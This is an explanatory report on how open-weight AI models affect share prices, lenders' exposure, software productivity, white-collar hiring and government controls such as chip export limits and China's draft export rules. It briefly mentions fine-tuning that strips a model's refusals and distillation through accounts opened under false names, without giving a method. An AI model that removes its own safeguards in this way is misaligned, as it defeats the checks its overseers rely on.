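Regulators will find this exposure hard to see. The UK can designate a company as a critical third party and oversee it directly if a failure in its services would threaten the financial system. Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that this could include an AI service provider, but that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone. The regime suits a closed provider or a large host. If 50 banks run the same downloaded weights on their own computers, there may be no service to oversee, and nothing unusual would appear on any bank's list of suppliers. Supervisors would have to ask each bank which base model its agents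 are built on, including agents that come inside software it buys from other companies.

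## How model releases affect share prices and borrowing

The release of a new AI model can lower a company's share price even if the company has never used the model. The price depends on the profits investors expect the company to make, and a release can change those expectations in a day. Lenders are also at risk if they lent to the company based on the same expectations.

### Two ways a release can lower a share price

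Suppose a company pays out all its profits, the profits grow by g a year forever, and investors want a return of r. The company is then worth

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

If r is 9% and g is 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors cut their growth forecast from 5% to 4.2%, that multiple drops to about 21 and the shares lose a sixth of their value, even if no customer has left yet.

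A cheap open-weight model can lower the profits investors expect from closed developers, because customers gain an alternative and the developers have less time to charge a premium. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens when it launched in July 2026, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Expected profits at chipmakers may also fall if good models need less computing power than investors had assumed.

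A capable agent threatens companies whose products it might replace. Suppose the invoice supplier pays $600 a year for each of 50 employees who use the accounting software. If an agent does most of the work and only ten employees still need the software, the vendor's annual income from this customer falls from $30,000 to $6,000. The vendor could respond by charging per invoice or selling its own agent. An open-weight model would make that agent cheaper to build, so its release can help a software company even if it hurts developers of closed models.

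### Does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for steam power. Optimists about AI shares make the same argument about computing.

Whether total spending rises depends on how much more customers use when the price falls. If the price of a million tokens falls from $50 to $15, customers have to use 3.3 times as many tokens for spending to stay the same. Spending grows by 80% if use rises sixfold, but falls by 40% if use only doubles.

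Demand for chips depends on how much computing models use, and a lower price does not always mean less computing per token. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese models are cheap. Scarce chips forced their developers to get more out of less hardware, which lowers demand for chips unless use grows enough to compensate. But the developers also accept lower profit margins, and companies that host open-weight models do not have to recover the cost of research. Price cuts for these last two reasons take money from closed developers but do not reduce the computing per token, so any extra use requires more chips.

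Running Kimi K3 well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each, according to Weinbach, an analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). Weinbach said the model "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing.

Investment forecasts have so far risen, as the optimists expected. In December 2025 analysts expected the five largest AI-focused technology companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 the forecast exceeded $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England. That is good for chipmakers' sales, but it does not show that cheap models caused the increase or that the investment will be profitable.

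### What an event study measures

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Researchers estimate a share's expected return from its past behaviour. If a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%, and the market falls 2%, its expected return is −3%. If the share falls 7%, its abnormal return is the difference, −4%. That is notable for a share that usually stays within 1 percentage point of its expected return, but not for one that often differs from it by 4 points.

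The formula cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news about the same company that arrive at the same time. According to *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026), a board investigation into Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, coincided in November 2026 with a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China and with a high inflation figure. The formula removes much of the inflation figure's effect, because that figure affected the whole market, but it leaves the effects of the investigation and the chip report combined.

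Comparing similar companies can sometimes show whether a share price fell for reasons specific to one company. On 20 November, Nvidia fell 13.8%, Micron 13.9%, AMD 13.3% and Broadcom 12.1%, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). Nvidia's own troubles probably explain little of its fall, since chipmakers without a scandal fell about as far.

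The choice of market index also matters more than it used to. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies in mid-2026, up from a quarter in 2022. If bad news about AI sends every AI share down 6% and leaves other shares unchanged, the index falls 3%. An AI share that usually moves 1.5 times as much as the index would then have an expected return of −4.5% and an abnormal return of only −1.5%. A study using this index would attribute three-quarters of the share's fall to the general market instead of to the AI news. An index without AI companies would avoid this problem.

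### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, a US market holiday, and Nvidia's shares rose over the rest of that week. On Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Broadcom's shares also fell about 17%.

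The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day. If Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the index, its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return −14%. But Nvidia made up about 7% of the index, so its fall accounted for about 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points. Measured against the rest of the market, which fell about 0.3%, its abnormal return was about −16%.

An event study dated to R1's release would have found no fall in share prices. Investors may have needed a week to understand the model, or they may have reacted more to each other's alarm than to the model.

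Nvidia's shares regained 9% the day after their January fall, but were still about 10% below their earlier price. They slumped again in April over US tariffs and reached a new record in June. Selling in January could still have been reasonable. If investors saw a 30% chance that efficient models would halve Nvidia's value, a 15% fall was justified, and so was a recovery once the danger seemed to have passed.

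### Agents and software shares, early 2026

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell almost 20%. Software, data and financial companies together lost about $285 billion in market value. Customers had had little time to cancel services, so investors were lowering their expectations of profits years ahead.

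Some of the selling that followed had a weaker basis. On 12 February, the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell about 15% after a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines promoted an AI tool for logistics. The large abnormal return in an event study would measure investors' worry rather than the tool's performance.

By late February the unease had spread to companies that were expected to benefit from agents. CGTN's *Nvidia shares slide as AI concerns mount* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 5% on 26 February despite strong results. If agents were about to replace much of the software industry, they would need a lot of computing power, which should have helped Nvidia. Investors who sold both software shares and Nvidia may have doubted that spending on AI would pay off, or may have wanted to take less risk.

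A software company that looks safe when it borrows may look much riskier after the next AI model release. The Bank of England's July report cited the falls in software share prices as a reason for financial firms to check for links between model releases and borrowers' credit risk. Some lenders already assess how AI could affect a borrower's business before they approve a loan.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

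Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. The next day, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, although it had reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. Shares in SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. In New York, Nvidia was down 1.2% and the Nasdaq 100 index 1.0% by 2pm.

Nvidia's share price does not support Gordon's description of K3's release as a possible second DeepSeek shock. If Nvidia's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100, they should have fallen 1.5%, but they fell slightly less. TSMC's fall is harder to interpret because chip shares had begun to sell off before K3 appeared.

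Z.AI's shares fell the most, losing almost 30% in Hong Kong. That makes sense if investors thought K3 would take Z.AI's customers, because a company with open weights has little protection when a competitor releases better ones for free.

Nvidia and the S&P 500 both reached record highs on 6 October, less than twelve weeks after K3's launch. In the much larger fall that followed, the S&P 500 dropped more than 11% from its record and Nvidia lost nearly half its value. By 1 December the index was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

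AP attributes the fall mainly to worries that AI would not bring enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Election victories for candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres added to those worries, as did the Huang affair. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, amid these events, so we would learn very little from an event study of that release.

Amazon released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Its shares rose 1.45% that day while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.31%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), so Amazon's abnormal return was close to zero.

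Researchers can now test the effect on closed developers more directly, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they have been volatile so far, peaking at $115.10 on the first day and closing at $88.30 on the second. Researchers will need months of trading data for a useful estimate of how the shares normally move with the market.

### How the exposure reaches lenders

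AI companies' current income does not cover the cost of their data centres. The five companies whose investment forecasts rose so steeply, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their computing operations. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expected in its November report that they would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that by 1 October the Bank had already counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year. That total presumably includes other borrowers and other kinds of debt.

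Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and little debt relative to their size, but weaker companies are also borrowing. AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced older debt. High-yield bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default.

Suppose a data-centre company borrows $1 billion for ten years at 8%, with equal yearly payments of about $149 million. It rents computing capacity to a developer of closed models and has $200 million a year left after running costs. If a cheap open-weight model takes some of the developer's customers and the developer negotiates a lower rent, the company can lose about a quarter of that $200 million before it misses a payment. A competitor's release can therefore cause losses for a pension fund that holds the loan, even if the fund owns no AI shares.

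The loan may also outlast the equipment. After five years the company would still owe about $595 million, and by then its chips might be too old to bring in much revenue. Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings, which last longer, but JP Morgan estimates that chips alone may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. How fast chips lose value is uncertain. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, and an open-weight model that runs well on them could extend their useful life.

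The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists the assumptions that could hurt lenders if they prove wrong: future demand for computing, the supply of power to data centres, and how fast buildings and chips lose value. Cheap open-weight models mainly affect demand for computing, which they could raise or lower depending on how much use grows.

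The Bank of England's November report put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. The total includes leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup facilities as well as borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). A guarantor pays only if the other party defaults, but many guarantees could fall due together if AI revenues are lower than expected. Some of these arrangements are also circular. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. This raises the chipmaker's reported sales, but it loses both a customer and its investment if the developer fails.

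### Shares bought with borrowed money

Investors who borrow to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. Hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trading rose about 40% in the year to mid-2026, and the funds' holdings had become more concentrated in sectors such as chips.

Some funds sold to the public have a similar effect by design. A fund that offers twice the daily return of Nvidia's shares holds $200 of exposure for every $100 its investors put in. When Nvidia fell 13.8% on 20 November, such a fund lost $27.60, leaving investors with $72.40 and the fund with $172.40 of exposure. To restore the two-to-one ratio, it had to sell $27.60 of that exposure, reducing it to $144.80. It would have to buy after a rise, so it amplifies movements in both directions. US funds of this type held about $200 billion in mid-2026, compared with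 $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, but they all adjust in the same direction on the same day.

The Bank of England has modelled a severe scenario in which investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. In this scenario, US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about half of that loss and the fall in shares for about 36%, so a regulator that watched only share prices would miss the larger cause. UK banks had already withstood stress tests at least as severe.

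November's fall in share prices was much smaller. Morningstar reports that hedge funds amplified it by reducing their borrowing, but that it hardly spread beyond shares. The Bank of England warned that in a worse fall, funds might cover their losses by selling government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for everyone. Even after November's fall, the Bank still considered share prices high by some measures, according to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*.

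### OpenAI's revenue and losses

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

If OpenAI's costs stayed at that level, its revenue would have to grow by 109% for it to break even. This would take about two years if revenue grew by 10% a quarter, and more than six years if it grew by 3%. A 20% price cut with no increase in use would reduce quarterly revenue by $2 billion and widen the loss to $12.9 billion. Use would have to rise by 25% to replace the lost revenue, and the extra use would require more computing.

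OpenAI's recent growth is in dispute. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Fortune, reported that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Axios reported that an earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full. Part of the apparent drop therefore comes from accounting.

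Small differences in such assumptions produce very different valuations. Suppose revenue starts at $50 billion and grows for five years, and investors then pay 25 times the company's annual profit. Its value at that point would be:

| Annual revenue growth | Profit is 25% of revenue | Profit is 15% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 30% | $1.2 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

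Revenue at least triples in every case and the company goes from making a loss to being very profitable, yet the highest value is more than three times the lowest. Competition from open-weight models could lower both growth and the profit margin, moving the estimate from the top left of the table to the bottom right.

### Can AI shares fall while the technology succeeds?

The Nasdaq Composite fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, while internet use kept growing. Investors had correctly expected the internet to change commerce but misjudged which companies would profit, how much and how soon. In November, Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, similarly said that AI investment was helping the British economy but saw risks if markets overvalue AI's returns or profits arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial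 stability* (2026).

Open-weight models make it easier for AI developers' share prices to diverge from how well the technology works. If a free model handles invoices as well as a closed one, a supplier can get the same work done for less money, and the closed model's developer may see its shares fall because the free model performs well.

A crash could still slow the technology down, because unprofitable developers depend on investors and lenders to fund the training of new models. Firms could keep using models they had already downloaded.

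Demand for chips stayed strong during the November fall. South Korea's exports more than doubled from a year earlier to a record $121.64 billion, largely because of chips. However, these sales reflect decisions to build data centres, some made months before, and are weak evidence of whether the finished data centres will earn back their cost. A failure of the technology would instead show up as companies giving up on agents after trying them, even at low prices, because checking and correcting the work cost more than the agents saved.

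## What agents do to jobs, output and economic forecasts

An agent that does one task much faster than a person may still add little to national output. Someone has to check its work and redo whatever it got wrong, which takes up some of the time saved. The firm has to find a use for the remaining time, and customers have to want whatever extra it produces.

### From one task to the whole economy

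The supplier's clerk works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them, or 40%, on complaints. If the invoice agent makes that work five times as fast, it takes 3.2 hours. The other 24 hours do not change, so the week's work takes 27.2 hours, 32% less than before. When a share s of a job becomes k times as fast, the time the job takes, as a share of the old time, is

(1 − s) + s/k

If complaints take 16 of a clerk's 40 hours of work and an agent lets the clerk handle them five times as fast, the work takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original time. Even an agent that dealt with complaints instantly would save only 40% of the time, because the clerk would still have 24 hours of other work.

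Mistakes and checking reduce the saving. If the clerk spends 1.6 hours a week redoing one complaint in ten by hand and another four hours checking the rest, the saving drops from 12.8 hours to 7.2, or 18% of a 40-hour week. Those hours are worth little to the supplier unless it reorganises, for example by having the clerk chase unpaid bills or dividing the work among fewer clerks.

If jobs like this one account for 10% of a country's production costs, an 18% saving on them lowers total costs by 1.8%. National output can rise by about as much, provided that people spend the time saved on equally valuable work. In this example, a fivefold speed-up produces a one-off gain of less than 2%. The gain would be larger if agents also took on work that nobody did before because it cost too much, such as comparing every invoice with its contract.

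### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage of software development. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now have tools that the data do not show. Other changes over that year could look like effects of AI, so they checked the method by applying it to coding tools without AI.

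| Stage | Output after adopting all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers using AI coding tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%.

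Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much. θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, twice as much code raises output by 21% at the next stage and by 9% at the one after. Ten times as much code raises the next stage's output by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

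The formula probably makes the limit look firmer than it is. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and code from better models may need less review.

Demand is a further limit. More new apps have appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps are worse or people need longer to discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which can be useful without attracting an audience.

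### How one company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

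AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. The remainder of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so He and colleagues cannot tell whether it came from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

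Developers do not seem to have split changes into several pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Review became the bottleneck as the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the faults may be ones that take years to cause trouble, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

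The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with decades-old software might gain much less. He and colleagues also measured output before release. If the later stages worked as they did for developers on GitHub, customers received far less than twice as much new software.

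### The missing white-collar jobs

If ten clerks each save 18% of their time, the supplier needs 8.2 clerks for the same work. It can keep all ten if lower costs bring in 22% more business. Otherwise, if one clerk in ten leaves each year, it can shrink to about eight in two years by not replacing those who leave. No one is laid off, so the reduction doesn't appear in layoff figures, but two applicants who would have started there have to look elsewhere.

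A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, found signs of this across the United States. It estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, not to layoffs. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

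The estimate assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million, compared with an actual 31.9 million. The gap disappears if growth since 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower anyway. An ageing population or the movement of office work abroad could have slowed it.

The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. The unwinding could explain why employment has fallen since 2023, but it should only have returned employment to its old path, and employment is now 1.5 million below that. Higher interest rates are a better explanation because they discourage firms from expanding. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, before agents were common, so agents cannot have started it.

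Comparing industries gives somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. The drop is small, since a share that is normally 20 postings in 100 would fall to between 18.4 and 19.4. Some of these industries also hired heavily during the pandemic.

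Other research is similarly mixed. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) summarises studies that found stable employment across the economy but less hiring of junior staff in industries exposed to AI. Other studies found that AI assistants helped inexperienced workers most, which should make those workers more attractive to employers. That advantage may disappear if an agent does the whole task instead of helping a junior worker do it.

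### Who gains from cheaper agents

Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether people have access to an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Open weights help most with access, because competition between hosts lowers the price. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Firms can also adapt open weights to local languages or unusual trades that large providers have little reason to serve.

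But adapting a model takes hardware and skill. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 a year to run and fine-tune its own copy. A bank that handles three million cases a year would pay 10 cents per case, but the supplier, with 30,000 cases, would pay $10. The supplier could instead rent the standard model cheaply from a host. It could also share an adapted copy with 99 similar firms, which would cut the cost to 10 cents per case, but all 100 firms would then share the copy's faults. Sharp and colleagues conclude that neither open nor closed models are inherently fairer, since closed models are easier to use but make customers dependent on the provider.

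Firms that can afford more agents keep their advantage when prices fall. If the price halves, a firm that could afford 10 agents can run 20, and one that could afford 10,000 can run 20,000. Having more agents hardly helps a firm pay invoices correctly, since one good agent may be enough. It helps more in a negotiation, where a large customer could have hundreds of agents searching for reasons to dispute the supplier's bills.

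Workers with the same access to AI tools do not all benefit equally. At the company that He and colleagues studied, workers had unlimited access, yet the heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Some of the heaviest users may have been more productive for other reasons.

Open weights also affect how owners, customers and workers divide the gains. Cheap open-weight models shift profit from AI developers to the firms that use them, and competition can lead those firms to pass some of it on to customers. Job applicants whom these firms no longer need benefit only as customers, unless the same cheap agents let them start businesses.

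### How past forecasts fared

Most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd had predicted, more boldly than most, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the prize problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

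Todd notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even if AI caused all of the 1.5 million missing jobs, they are only about 1% of US employment.

Some famous predictions about work came too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including the claims that radiologists would become obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. It tracks the most prominent claims, so its tally is a poor measure of forecasters in general, and some of the misses were close. One prediction was that AI would write 90% of all code in 2025. It did not, but by April 2026 the company in He and colleagues' study labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what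 they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. Murphy and colleagues collected forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. The vast majority of these forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was imminent. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel later forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and, for the first time, updated its summer 2025 answers on how AI would affect society by 2040.

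Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, consider a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of a new estimate that task time horizons double every four months instead of every 5.5. If a milestone is ten doublings away, that revision alone brings it 15 months closer.

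Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, however fast its abilities improve. The employment record so far fits this view, but it cannot show whether the spread will stay gradual. In software, the need for human review limited the gains, and a model that removed that need would also remove the limit.

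Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who consults only one expert, even a trusted one, therefore sees about half of that variation.

### Hiring, training and public budgets

A company that hires fewer juniors saves money now but may run short of experienced reviewers in five or ten years. The saving will have been sensible if AI can do the reviewing by then, but otherwise the company will have more code to review and fewer people who know how. It could instead hire a smaller group of juniors and train them to check agents' work, which costs money now but limits the harm if the company misjudges whether AI will be able to review code.

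Training programmes have to be funded before anyone knows how many people will need them. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that roughly 11 million US workers may need to change occupations over the next decade, with a range of six to 16 million. At an assumed $10,000 each, retraining them would cost between $60 billion and $160 billion. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A worker who starts a three-year course has to guess which jobs employers will still give to people rather than agents when it ends.

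The same uncertainty affects both government revenue and spending. If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid $80,000 a year, and a quarter of that would have gone in tax, the lost revenue is $30 billion a year. The loss is smaller if the workers found other jobs or if AI raised taxable profits. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That revenue may arrive years after the jobs disappear, or the gains may go to companies that pay tax in another country.

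Benefits that rise automatically when the economy weakens don't require a forecast. Unemployment insurance works this way, but in the United States it generally covers people who have lost a job, not graduates who never found one. If agents reduce employment mainly because employers hire fewer people, the programme would pay little to those most affected. A government could instead have training grants rise automatically when the share of recent graduates in work falls, even if nobody had yet established the cause.

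## What governments can do about open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. Governments can still control what people need to train or run a model, and they can set rules for its release and use. Most of these controls also burden people who use models lawfully.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restriction slows developers long before they have weights to publish. It also affects models that a government trains in secret and never releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the most dangerous model may be one of these secret models, and gives that as a reason to care more about chips than about open weights.

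The chip shortage does affect Chinese developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Yet in Raschka's December comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best closed models by only three months. Smuggled chips, efficient training and distillation may all have helped Chinese developers keep up. Chip restrictions also do nothing about weights that are already public.

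Chip controls may even encourage developers to publish their weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a developer with few chips struggles to serve its customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for customers on their own hardware. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a public model. The controls cost American chipmakers sales, and lawful buyers in some other countries have to apply for licences because officials fear the chips will end up in China.

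### Training and distillation

A government can require developers to report very large training runs, as the 2023 US executive order did until President Trump rescinded it. Few companies can afford such runs, so the rule would burden few of them. But it would not cover the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because that takes far less computing power.

Distillation is harder to regulate. Anthropic wants the government to crack down on "industrial-scale" distillation, which Amodei says lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions over it, according to the Trivium China Podcast. In their open letter that month, Microsoft and more than 200 other organisations defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. Both the signatories and Amodei would accept targeted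 legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

Governments could disagree about what counts as unlawful distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. One developer might openly buy 100,000 model-written answers to customer complaints and train an invoice agent on them, while another collects 100 million answers through thousands of accounts opened under false names. A rule against false accounts would stop only the second developer, while a rule against all distillation would stop both, along with much ordinary research. Both rules would be hard to enforce against someone who distils an open-weight model on private machines, because no provider sees the requests.

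### Tests before release

Amodei also wants mandatory tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber and biological dangers and for behaviour their developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The exemption matters because testing has a fixed cost. If the tests cost $2 million, a developer that spent $300 million on training would pay less than 1% extra, but a university laboratory that spent $500,000 would pay four times its training budget.

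A country can test models before release only if their developers fall within its jurisdiction. If an American model failed and its developer withheld it, a Chinese developer could still publish a similar one, and Americans could download it the same day. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September. This is much more limited than a shared test that both governments would enforce.

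Someone also has to decide which results should stop a release. Otherwise a developer could fail the test and publish the weights anyway.

### Publication in the United States

US export rules have placed few restrictions on published weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. As of August 2026, Cheung and Wang knew of no replacement.

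A developer might have needed a licence to place its closed model in a data centre in Brazil, but the exemption would have let it publish the same weights worldwide without one.

A law against publishing weights might also violate the US Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are numbers that people cannot read the way they read source code, so the ruling may not extend to them. Developers would probably wait years for the courts to decide whether such a law was valid.

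### China's draft export controls

At a court-sponsored roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University in China proposed three tiers of rules for open models, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of ordinary models would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. In the third tier, developers would generally not publish technology central to national security.

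On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published draft export controls. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Models with at least 2 trillion weights, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could need a licence, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds that size. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

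商务部 (2026) told reporters how the controls would apply to open models. They would not cover technology that is already public, so K3's existing weights should be unaffected. Publishing new weights that contain restricted technology would count as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. A developer presumably could not publish anything in the prohibited category. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API, website or app without an export licence, but a developer would need one to install the model on servers abroad.

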